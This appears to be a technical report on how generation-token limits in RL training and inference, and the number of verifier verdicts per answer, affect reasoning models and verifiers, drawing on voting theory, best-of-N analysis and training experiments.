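# Reasoning-Token Budgets in Training and at Inference: When Longer Reasoning and More Verdicts Improve Verifiers, and for Which Models

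## What reasoning tokens, generation limits and verdicts are

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working before it gives an answer. This working takes time and money, so developers limit how much of it a model may write during both training and use. These limits matter especially for verifiers, which are models that judge whether an answer, a program or a proof is correct. A verifier can use extra computation to reason longer before one judgment or to judge the same answer several times. It is not obvious when either is worth the extra computation.

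### Tokens and chains of thought

Language models produce text in tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word or part of a long one. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because the choice is partly random, the same prompt can lead to different responses on different runs.

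Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, including those the model has written, so a model that writes down the intermediate results of a long calculation can use them later. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks large models to write intermediate steps, improved their results in arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning.

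Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates while working towards an answer or a judgment. Users often don't see them. OpenAI hides them from developers but bills for them as output. It says a model usually generates between a few hundred and tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem.

### How training makes responses longer

Today's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model samples responses, some procedure scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can do the scoring by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the submitted code against a set of tests. Manning's *Reasoning & Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of *The RLHF Book*, summarizes the procedure as a loop of sampling several answers, checking them, taking a training step towards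 the correct ones, and repeating.

Responses can grow longer in that loop even though nothing in it directly rewards length. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, rewarded a model for correct final answers and for keeping to a set format. During training, its responses grew steadily longer, and its average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. One plausible explanation is that rechecking a step or trying another approach sometimes corrects a wrong answer. Responses that do this would then earn reward more often, so training would make both habits more frequent.

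The DeepSeek team used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and many later studies use it or a variant. For each question, the model samples a group of responses, called rollouts, and GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn zero. The average is 0.25, so the update pushes the model towards the four correct rollouts and away from the other twelve. If all 16 earn the same score, the group contributes almost nothing to learning, even if all of them were wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. A tight length limit can cause this on hard problems, because rollouts that reach the limit before finishing usually all score zero.

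### Four budgets

Researchers use the word "budget" for at least four quantities, and results about one do not automatically carry over to another.

The generation limit in training is the maximum number of tokens in one rollout. Guo and colleagues set it at 32,768 and doubled it to 65,536 late in training. At the limit the software cuts the response off, which is known as truncation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, a study of competitive programming at ByteDance, write the consequence as a formula:

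reward = score × 1[length ≤ L]

The score is 1 if the program passes all tests and 0 otherwise, and the bracketed term is 1 if the response fits within the limit L and 0 if it does not. L was 90,000 tokens in most of their runs. A correct program that exceeds the limit therefore gets the same reward as a wrong one. Because the training limit affects what the model learns, some researchers lower it to teach the model to reason more briefly. ThinkPrune, a method described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), does this by tightening the limit from round to round.

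The generation limit at inference caps how many tokens a trained model can produce in one response. Raising it allows longer responses but doesn't change the model. The context window is a separate limit that covers both the input and the response. A verifier's input includes the whole solution it is judging, so a long solution leaves less of the window for reasoning.

A user can sample many answers to the same question instead of lengthening one response. Self-consistency returns the most common answer, and it raised the DeepSeek model's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. It requires answers that a program can match against one another, so it works for numbers but poorly for code or proofs. Best-of-N returns whichever of N answers a verifier scores highest. Neither method can return a correct answer that is not in the sample, so their accuracy cannot exceed pass@k, the share of problems for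 which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The number of answers sampled in use is separate from the group size in GRPO, though both are often 16. GRPO samples its group during training to compare the answers with one another, and the user never sees them.

The last budget is the number of verdicts per answer. A verdict is one sampled judgment by a verifier on one answer. Verifiers that reason have their own generation limits, in training and in use, so an experiment with a separate answering model and verifier can have two sets of limits.

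Generating N answers of average length A, and V verdicts of average length B on each answer, takes N × (A + V × B) tokens. Zhang, Guo and colleagues' trained verifier used about 10,000 tokens per verdict. At that length, 4 answers of 20,000 tokens with 8 verdicts each take 400,000 tokens, including 320,000 for the verdicts. The same number of tokens would be enough to generate 20 answers of that length without verdicts.

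### The limit is not the length

A higher generation limit lets a model write more, but whether it does depends on the model and the problem. Studies that report only the limit leave out how many tokens the model generated.

A "16,000-token budget" may be a ceiling in one experiment and a target in another. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* guide describes a hard cap on total output, which covers both reasoning and the reply, and an "effort" setting that influences the amount of reasoning but doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens. The model may skip reasoning on easy requests. Each response separately reports how many reasoning tokens were used; in the guide's sample record, it is 312 of 348 output tokens. An older scheme let developers set a reasoning budget in tokens, but this was also a target, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* guide warns that the model may stop well before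 reaching it. Claude models numbered 4.7 and later reject requests that set such a budget.

Responses can get shorter while accuracy rises, even if the limit stays the same. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on text versions of computer games, then tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The test limit was about 32,000 tokens both before and after training. Accuracy rose by 7.44 percentage points, while average length fell from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700 and the share of truncated responses fell from 22.55% to 6.54%. Part of the gain may come from responses that now reach an answer before the limit, but we can't tell how much from the averages. Unlike in the DeepSeek example, RL here made a model that already wrote at length more concise.

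The share of responses that a limit truncates varies just as much. In one of Zhang, Guo and colleagues' runs, the average response reached about 70,000 tokens under a 90,000-token limit, so responses were probably truncated regularly. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a limit of about 16,000 tokens, chosen so that fewer than 10% of rollouts exceeded it at the start. Doubling the limit would have quite different effects in these two settings, so a limit is hard to interpret without the average response length and the share of responses truncated.

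If the generation limit is too low in use, a model can use all its tokens on reasoning and return no visible answer, and the customer still pays. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together.

### From one solution to several verdicts

Mechanical checks do not work for every answer. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule that fails to recognise "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer, and a proof written in prose may have no final number to compare. Learned verifiers can handle such cases. They were once usually score-only, meaning that they read a solution and output a single number, the estimated probability that the solution was correct.

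Trained generative verifiers write out their reasoning before they judge. They date back to *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), which fine-tuned language models to produce a written check followed by Yes or No. *Heimdall* (2025) added RL and much longer reasoning. By July 2026, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* was treating repeated evaluation as one of several ways to scale verification.

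In an example from the 2024 work, the verifier receives a problem and a proposed solution. In the problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half that time recording it, and 90 minutes editing it, and the question is what percentage of her working time she spent editing. The solution correctly finds a total of 4 + 2 + 1.5 = 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and answers 12%. The correct answer is 1.5 / 7.5, or 20%.

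A score-only verifier gave this solution 0.84, a fairly confident acceptance. The generative verifier checked the solution step by step, found at the last step that the editing time should be in hours, calculated 20%, and output No. A verdict is one such pass, including both the reasoning and the final Yes or No.

Written reasoning can itself go wrong, so Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues sampled 32 verdicts on each solution. For each verdict they recorded the probability that the model assigned to Yes at the end, and they took the average as the score:

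score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₃₂) / 32

The flawed solution about Carol's song scored 0.25. That average could come from 8 verdicts accepting with near certainty and 24 rejecting, in which case a single verdict would be wrong a quarter of the time. Another flawed solution, about the price of streaming services, scored 0.0015, so nearly all the verdicts must have rejected it. A third, with an algebra mistake, scored 0.438. This is only slightly below one half, so the average still rejects the solution, but a single verdict could easily have accepted it. These examples were chosen to show the method catching errors, so they don't indicate how often it fails.

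Verdicts can also be combined by other rules, such as counting acceptances, as Zhang, Guo and colleagues do. Their system stops revising a program once every verdict accepts it, and finally returns the program with the most acceptances. Under any such rule, the benefit depends on the verdicts making different mistakes, because voting cannot correct a misreading that recurs in every verdict. Running a standard score-only verifier repeatedly does not help, since it computes the same number each time.

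### Precision and recall

A verifier can fail by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one, and a single accuracy figure hides which of the two it does. Take an invented verifier that judges 200 answers, half of them correct:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 96 of 120, or 80%. Recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 96 of 100, or 96%. This verifier is too lenient, rejecting few correct answers but accepting nearly a quarter of incorrect ones. Before RL training, Zhang, Guo and colleagues' verifier was similar, with recall of about 0.96 and precision of about 0.78. Training left recall unchanged and raised precision to about 0.89, mostly by teaching the model to reject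 faulty programs it had previously accepted.

Precision also depends on the share of correct answers among those the verifier judges. Suppose the invented verifier judges 200 answers to harder problems, of which only 25 are correct, and makes errors at the same rates as before. It accepts 24 of the 25 correct answers and 42 of the 175 wrong ones, so its precision drops to 24 of 66, or 36%. Precision figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if the share of correct answers was similar in both.

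### Three questions for the evidence

This report covers whether a higher generation limit improves a model during training or in use, whether more verdicts on the same answer improve the judgment, and whether the size of the model changes either effect.

The cleanest test of a generation limit compares two runs that differ only in that limit and reports output length and truncation for both. The cleanest test of verdicts keeps the answers and the verifier fixed and varies only the number of verdicts. Preferably, it also reports the tokens used, since the same tokens could have been used to generate more answers. The effect of model size is harder to isolate because bigger models often also differ from smaller ones in training. For instance, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues compared verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters, but the largest came from the newer Gemma 2 generation and the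 other two from the original Gemma.

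## What theory predicts about longer reasoning and more verdicts

Taking the majority of several verdicts treats a verifier as a jury. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a large enough jury almost never errs if its jurors are independent and each does better than chance. Verdicts sampled from one model meet only part of that condition. The much newer theories of longer reasoning and best-of-N selection also rest on assumptions that real models can violate.

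### Majority voting and shared errors

Let p be the probability that a single verdict is right, and suppose that verdicts are independent. The majority of an odd number k of verdicts is then right with probability

M(k, p) = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), for j from (k + 1)/2 to k

C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j verdicts from k, so the sum covers every outcome in which more than half the verdicts are right. With p = 0.8, accuracy reaches 0.942 with 5 verdicts and 0.996 with 15. If p is below one half, voting lowers accuracy. With p = 0.3, accuracy falls to 0.16 with 5 verdicts and 0.05 with 15.

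In practice p differs between answers. A verifier may catch a slip in arithmetic nearly every time and miss a subtle gap in a proof nearly every time, because every verdict comes from the same model reading the same text. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, describe this problem in human juries, where one misleading piece of evidence can sway all the jurors. They argue that within a single case it is plausible that the votes are independent, but not that every juror is more likely to be right than wrong. Similarly, repeated verdicts on a given answer are independent because they are separate random draws from one distribution, but p may not exceed one half for every answer.

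Take a verifier whose verdicts are right with probability 0.8 on 90% of items and 0.3 on the other 10%:

| Verdicts | Accuracy on the 90% | Accuracy on the 10% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.864 |
| 15 | 0.996 | 0.050 | 0.901 |
| 19 | 0.998 | 0.033 | 0.902 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.900 |

Five verdicts bring about three quarters of the gain that voting can bring here. With more verdicts, accuracy rises slightly above 0.90 and then falls back to it, because the majority converges faster when p is further from one half, and 0.8 is further from it than 0.3. At 15 verdicts, errors on the easy items lower overall accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, while majorities that are correct by chance on the hard items raise it by 0.5. Both amounts shrink to zero as the number of verdicts grows.

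Dietrich and Spiekermann give a condition under which accuracy climbs steadily to a limit below 1. For any margin, at least as many items must have p that far above one half as have p that far below it. The example fails this condition because 10% of items have p = 0.3 and none have p = 0.7. If p were 0.7 on the easy items instead of 0.8, the condition would hold and accuracy would approach 0.90 without overshooting.

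*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general version for acceptance. As the number of verdicts grows, the majority vote approaches accepting all answers that a single verdict would accept more than half the time, half of those it would accept exactly half the time, and no others. This holds separately for correct and wrong answers, so extra verdicts can lower precision. When there are many candidate answers to choose from, precision falls if voting multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

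In Iyengar's example, 40% of answers are correct. The verifier always accepts 90% of these and always rejects the rest, so voting changes nothing for them. Of the wrong answers, 60% are plausible enough that the verifier accepts them three times in four, and it accepts the rest one time in twenty. It therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers with a single verdict and 60% with a majority vote over unlimited verdicts, which lowers precision from 56% to 50%. Iyengar found that voting can help or hurt real judges, depending on the benchmark.

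Using judges from different developers might seem to restore independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, which labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A label counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391, which Kohli converts into a number of effective votes:

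effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Nine independent judges of this accuracy would be right in 99.99% of their unanimous decisions, but the real panel was right in only 90.9% of its own. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Repeated verdicts from a single model probably share more errors than the verdicts of these panels do.

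Two verifiers with the same number of effective votes can have different ceilings. A verifier with p = 0.9 on half the items and 0.6 on the other half has the same average accuracy (0.75) and φ (0.12) as the one in the worked example, but its majority accuracy tends to 1 because p exceeds one half on every item. The ceiling depends on the share of items that most verdicts get wrong, and finding that share takes repeated verdicts on items whose correct label is known.

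### Requiring every verdict to accept

A majority rule treats accepting a faulty step and rejecting a sound one as equally bad, but the consequences often differ. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system may build on a faulty step it has accepted, whereas after rejecting a sound step it often only needs to try again. This favours a stricter rule, such as accepting an answer only if all the verdicts are positive.

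If each verdict accepts an answer with probability q, then k independent verdicts all accept it with probability q^k. Suppose q is 0.95 for correct answers and 0.2 for wrong ones. A rule that requires all eight of eight verdicts to accept will pass 0.95^8, or 66%, of the correct answers and 0.2^8, or about 1 in 390,000, of the wrong ones. Requiring only five of the eight passes almost every correct answer, but also about 1% of the wrong ones.

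If the averages stay the same but q varies between answers, verdicts share errors. In this example, verdicts always accept 90% of the correct answers and accept the other 10% half the time. One wrong answer in ten is convincing enough to have a q of 0.95, and the rest have a q of about 0.117.

| Rule | Correct accepted, same q | Wrong accepted, same q | Correct accepted, varying q | Wrong accepted, varying q |
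|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 95% | 20% | 95% | 20% |
| At least 5 of 8 | 99.96% | 1.0% | 93.6% | 10.1% |
| All 8 | 66% | 0.0003% | 90% | 6.6% |

Correlation makes the unanimity rule accept more correct answers and more wrong ones than the independent calculation suggests, because the average of q^8 is never smaller than the eighth power of the average q. The rule therefore loses most of its protection against wrong answers. If half of the answers are correct, precision drops from nearly 100% to 93%.

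The same arithmetic applies to a verifier that checks a solution step by step and passes it only if every step passes. With a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, a correct solution of 100 steps passes only 37% of the time. Balcan and colleagues avoid this by letting the generator retry a rejected step instead of discarding the whole solution. They prove that retrying can make a generator reliable even if it has only a small chance of writing a correct next step, and that wrongful acceptances determine how often the system still outputs a faulty solution. For some classes of verifier, however, allowing one more wrongful acceptance during learning avoids an arbitrarily large number of wrongful rejections.

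Their proofs assume that the class of verifiers being learned contains one that agrees with a human expert about every step, which is a strong assumption when the verifier checks proofs written in prose.

### The relative budget in training

Turning to length, Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that the effect of a generation limit in training depends on how many tokens the model needs. They define the relative budget of a problem as

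ξ = H / E[T]

H is the generation limit, T is the number of tokens the model writes before it first reaches a correct solution, and E[T] is the average of T for the model before training. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, ξ = H/E[T] is 0.25 for a weak model that needs 32,000 tokens on average and 2 for a strong model that needs 4,000.

In the theory, a rollout that solves the problem within the limit earns H − T + 1, so earlier solutions earn more, and any other rollout earns zero. The main theorem bounds how far the trained model falls short of the best model within a fixed distance κ of the starting one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

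shortfall ≤ constant × H × log(|R| / δ) / (c₀ × n)

Here n is the number of rollouts and |R| is the number of reward functions considered. The important term is c₀, the probability that a rollout earns a reward at least √κ standard deviations above the average, on the problem where this is least likely. If such rollouts are rare, RL needs many samples. The factor H alone is not a reason to avoid a long limit, since the highest possible reward is also H.

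Three regimes follow. In the table, f(ξ) is the probability, up to a constant factor, of solving a problem within a fraction ξ of the average time.

| Regime | Relative budget | c₀ | Gain per training iteration | Rollouts needed for a guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient | far below 1 | shrinks with f(ξ) | shrinks with the square root of f(ξ) | grow as f(ξ)^(−3/2) |
| Balanced | around 1 | stays clear of zero | largest | fewest |
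| Ample | far above 1 | stays clear of zero | shrinks as 1/ξ | grow at least in proportion to ξ |

The theorem assumes that E[T] is finite and that the reward has no errors. The spread of T must grow in proportion to its average, which excludes problems where a few solutions take far longer than the rest. Halving the available time must not reduce the chance of an early solution by more than a constant factor. In the balanced regime, success and failure must both remain reasonably likely, and successful solutions must still vary in length.

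Wachi and colleagues model T with a gamma distribution, which describes the time needed to find K insights one after another at a constant rate. With K = 4, doubling the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens raises the weak model's chance of solving the problem from 1.9% to 14%. The chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one correct solution rises from 26% to 92%, so many more groups provide a useful training signal. The strong model's success rate only rises from 96% to nearly 100%. A much weaker model with ξ = 0.01 also gains almost nothing, because it still succeeds fewer than two times in a million with the doubled limit.

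The theory predicts that a longer limit helps most when the model is just short of the tokens it needs. "Weak" and "strong" are relative to the problem, so a strong model given harder problems is in the weak model's position. Making the model better also raises ξ, because it lowers E[T]. Wachi and colleagues suggest that this is one reason to train a model on worked solutions before RL. For the same reason, ξ changes during RL. In the gamma model it grows linearly over the iterations, so a limit that was balanced at the start becomes ample.

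The reward is the part of the theory that least resembles current practice. Wachi and colleagues leave open the usual case, in which a correct answer earns 1 and any other earns 0. This gap matters most for the strong model. With 0/1 rewards, GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of 16 correct rollouts. By the gamma calculation, half of the strong model's groups would already be entirely correct at 8,000 tokens, and nearly all of them would be at 16,000. Learning on that problem would then stop, whereas the theory's bonus for speed keeps it going slowly. That bonus also favors shorter solutions, so the theory cannot explain why the DeepSeek model's responses grew longer during training.

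The assumption of a finite average is also a problem. T is infinite for a response that never reaches a correct solution, so if a model sometimes settles on a wrong answer and stops, E[T] is infinite too. Raising the limit does not help such a response. Wachi and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by averaging only over correct responses, so the ξ they measure is not quite the ξ in the theorem.

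Wachi and colleagues checked the predicted regimes on 20 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, sampling 100 solutions per problem from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They then applied different length limits to the recorded solutions and calculated the rewards. The variance of the reward, their measure of the learning signal, was negligible at low ξ and highest at about 1.5 to 2, somewhat above the 1.0 to 1.4 that the gamma model gives. No model was being trained, so this check confirms only that solution lengths have roughly the assumed distribution. Qwen3-4B was an exception because its lengths had two peaks and did not fit a gamma curve, although the main theorem does not need one. They also trained two of the models under different limits, and accuracy rose sharply near ξ = 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5.

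The theory is about solving problems and doesn't fit verifiers well. A verifier that answers Yes or No can be right half the time by guessing after a few tokens. Correct verdicts are therefore common even under a very short limit, and the deficient regime may never appear. But many of the rewarded verdicts involve no real checking. A longer limit could still help by making careful checking possible, but ξ would not measure that benefit.

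### Choosing among answers with an imperfect judge

A user who samples many answers still needs to pick one. Consider first a verifier that only accepts or rejects, with the final answer drawn at random from those it accepts. If a is the probability that a sampled answer is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted at all, Iyengar shows that N answers give

success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

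On any one problem, the success rate never falls as N grows, but it levels off at a/s, the verifier's precision. Suppose 30% of the sampled answers are correct and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, as in the unanimity example. The ceiling is then 67%. Four answers reach 60%, and 16 come within a tenth of a percentage point of the ceiling, even though at least one of the 16 is correct 99.7% of the time. Better verdicts raise the ceiling. Accepting an answer when at least five of eight verdicts approve it would raise the ceiling to 98% if verdicts were independent, but only to 80% with the shared errors in the table above.

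Best-of-N is riskier, because it seeks out the highest score. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study it in a model simple enough to solve with pen and paper. A linear function, the teacher, determines the true value for each input. A second model learns from noisy examples by Bayesian linear regression, so its predictions for a new input follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. It draws k predictions, and a judge scores each one by

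score = −(prediction − judge's target)²

The judge's target comes from its own linear function, which may differ from the teacher's. The system picks a prediction with probability proportional to exp(score / T), where T is now a temperature. At T = 0 this is best-of-N, and a higher T makes the choice depend less on the score.

Suppose the true value is 10, the predictions centre on 10 with s = 1, and the judge's target is 11. A single prediction has an expected squared error of 1. At T = 0, the expected error is 0.77 with two predictions, 0.83 with four and 0.97 with 16, and it approaches 1 as the number grows. A few samples help because the judge rules out predictions that are far off. With many samples, the judge can nearly always pick one close to 11. If the target were 12, the error would approach 4, much worse than without selection. With unlimited samples at T = 0, selection beats a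 single prediction only if the judge's squared error is smaller than the prediction's expected squared error.

A less strict choice limits the damage. With the target at 11 and T = 2, the error falls to 0.75 even with unlimited samples, because the system settles on values between the model's predictions and the judge's target. Halder and Pehlevan derive an approximate best number of samples for fairly high temperatures:

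k = (4/3) × t* / (t* − t), with t = T / (2s²) and t* = 3 × C₂ / C₁

C₁ is s² + 2Δ_TΔ_R, and C₂ is C₁ + Δ_R². Δ_T is the gap between the model's average prediction and the true value, and Δ_R is the gap between that average prediction and the judge's target. The formula applies when C₁ and C₂ are positive and t is below t*. Above t*, more samples always help. As the judge's target moves away from the model's predictions, t* usually rises, so the choice must be less strict for extra samples to remain safe.

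When the judge's target is exactly right and T = 0, the error falls roughly as 1/k². When T > 0, selection is softer and only partly corrects the model's bias. If the model's predictions are too low on average, a judge whose target is slightly too high therefore gives a better result than a perfectly accurate one.

Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same patterns in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics problems, with a small general-purpose model as the judge. They found a best number of samples and a best temperature. With a specialised judge that checks each step, the error fell as a power of k for several models, though not at the 1/k² rate. They describe the agreement with theory as qualitative, which seems right, since errors in the theoretical model lie on a continuous scale, while most mathematical answers are either right or wrong.

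For right-or-wrong answers, Iyengar proves that as N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the fraction of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. Sampling more answers therefore hurts if the judge's top scores go disproportionately to persuasive wrong answers. Sampling more verdicts per answer reduces only the random part of the judge's error. In Halder and Pehlevan's terms, averaging noisy scores would make the judge's target clearer but no closer to the truth.

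If wrong answers do harm, the best number of samples can be very low. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, weigh the benefit of correct answers against the harm from wrong ones that pass the verifier. With error rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B on programming tasks, the best number of samples was three or fewer, even when the compute used for sampling was ignored.

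Longer solutions bring a further risk if a verifier guides the generator while it writes. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that small verifier errors can accumulate. In their example, a generator should produce strings of the letters a and b with equal probability, but the verifier slightly overrates any string that ends in a. If it overrates them by 1%, a string of 10,000 letters contains on average about 25 too many a's, or half a standard deviation. This gap, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the length. They prove that for a broad class of verifier errors, a generator can avoid this growth by sometimes deleting its latest step and trying again.

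## Experiments that change the generation limit during training

According to the relative-budget theory, raising the generation limit should help most when a model runs out of tokens shortly before it would have finished. Testing this takes a lot of compute because longer rollouts add to every training step. Researchers also often change the training data or software along with the limit, so few comparisons completely isolate the limit's effect.

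### 14,000 tokens against 32,000

The largest experiment is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with an RL recipe they call ScaleRL. Their standard runs allowed 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the written solution, about 14,000 in all. Another run raised the reasoning allowance to 32,768 tokens and kept the batch at 768 rollouts.

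Every 100 training steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the training data, with 16 answers per problem. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without bound. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

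| Limit | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14k | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 32k | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |

B is almost the same in both runs, so the slow start shows up mainly in C_mid, which is 4.4 times as large with the longer limit. On the 80 GPUs that Khatri and colleagues used for a typical run, the model reaches the halfway point after 32 hours with the short limit and after almost six days with the long one. The following values come from putting the fitted parameters into the formula, with an assumed R₀ of 0.3 for both runs:

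| GPU-hours | Share of eventual gain, 14k | Share of eventual gain, 32k | Pass rate, 14k | Pass rate, 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 79% | 18% | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 93% | 44% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 20,000 | 98% | 75% | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 50,000 | 99.7% | 94% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 98% | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On this assumption, the curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours, or 18 days on 80 GPUs. If the starting pass rate were between 0.1 and 0.4, they would cross between about 28,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours. Comparing the two limits after 10,000 GPU-hours would show which is better for a run of that length, but would lead a team to choose the wrong one for a long run.

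Part of the delay arises because the horizontal axis is compute. Longer rollouts use more compute, so the 32k run makes fewer updates per GPU-hour. The published curves don't show how much of the delay would remain if the axis were training steps.

A plausible reason for the higher asymptote is that some problems take this model more than 12,000 tokens of reasoning to solve. Under the shorter limit, further training can help with those problems only if the model learns shorter solutions, whereas the longer limit also lets it learn the long ones.

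The size of the gain is uncertain. Khatri and colleagues repeated the 14k run three times and settled on an error margin of 0.02 for the asymptote. The difference of 0.035 is larger than that, but there was only one 32k run, and errors of 0.02 in opposite directions would erase the difference. The effect is more likely to be real because the 32k model also overtook the 14k model on separate benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the first half of its training correctly predicted the rest.

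Khatri and colleagues do not describe a test of both models under the same limit. If each model was tested under its own training limit, some of the gain could come from having more tokens during the test rather than from a difference in what the models learned.

A larger batch had nearly the same effect as a longer limit. With 2,048 rollouts per batch and the 14k limit, C_mid was 10,909 and the asymptote was again 0.645. A longer limit is therefore one of several ways to trade early progress for a better final result. A larger model raised the asymptote further, to 0.710.

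In ScaleRL's standard runs, when a response reached a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the software inserted a sentence telling the model that its time was up and that it should answer. Most responses therefore ended before the limit, and the truncation rate stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. The limit could still have had a substantial effect, because an interrupted response ends properly but may contain only part of the reasoning that the problem needed.

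When Khatri and colleagues trained with GRPO or an early baseline instead of ScaleRL, training became unstable once the generation limit cut off 10 to 15% of responses, and performance did not recover without intervention. In the ScaleRL run with the longer limit, the share of truncated responses rose briefly to about 4% and then fell below 2%.

### Lasting damage from short limits

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, tested starting with a short limit, which reduces the compute needed early in training, and raising it later. They used programming problems and mostly a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Runs with longer limits ended with higher accuracy and longer, more varied responses. Runs that started with a short limit remained behind on all three measures even after the limit was raised. The shortfall was greater when the first limit was tighter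 and when the model had trained under it for longer. Beyond a certain point, raising the limit brought almost no recovery.

The damage may occur because RL can only reinforce responses that the model samples. Under a tight limit, long attempts get no reward, so training makes them rarer. After the limit rises, the model samples few long attempts for RL to reinforce. Falling diversity makes this worse because more groups of rollouts receive identical scores, and those groups provide almost no training signal.

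Li, Huang and colleagues present these results as training curves and give no numbers for the size of the loss. A run whose limit rises late also has fewer steps left under the longer limit, which could explain some of the gap, though probably not the lack of recovery.

How training treats truncated responses also matters. In the same study, Li, Huang and colleagues took the truncated responses that did not end in repetition and excluded a random share of them from the update instead of scoring them as failures. Excluding 30% of these responses made responses lengthen about as fast as excluding all of them, without the rapid fall in accuracy that came with full exclusion.

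The 4B model was trained at 4K with this change and with changes to the sampling temperature and the limits on each update. It scored 37.7% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, when tested at 4K and 38.7% when tested at 8K. For DAPO, a common variant of GRPO, the scores were 35.9% and 36.3%. Training at 4K with these changes roughly matched the older methods at 6K and used 40 to 50% less compute. Some of the harm from a short limit may therefore come from penalizing unfinished work, and a different scoring rule can reduce that harm.

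Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Athena-Brain Technical Report*, provide a second comparison, using an 8-billion-parameter model meant to run on board a robot. Before training it for robot tasks, they gave it a round of general RL and compared limits of 4K, 8K and 16K tokens, starting from the same model and using the same small dataset. The 4K limit clearly reduced performance on complex reasoning tasks. The 16K limit gave the best results, with responses only moderately longer.

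The standard test limit in that project was 40,960 tokens. If that limit also applied to this comparison, the 4K model did worse despite having plenty of room at test time, so the difference must come from what it learned in training. The same control would have made the ScaleRL result easier to interpret.

The reward in the robotics experiment also favoured correct answers that used fewer tokens, and average length fell under all three limits. The results therefore apply to choosing a limit while training a model to be brief, and might differ without that reward for brevity. Li, Liu and colleagues compared the models after only 40 training steps, when the rewards were levelling off. The longest limit was already ahead by then, whereas in ScaleRL it was behind for most of the run. One likely reason is that counting steps ignores the extra compute used by long rollouts. Another is that the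 robot model had already learned from long worked solutions, so a 4K limit probably cut off reasoning it could already do.

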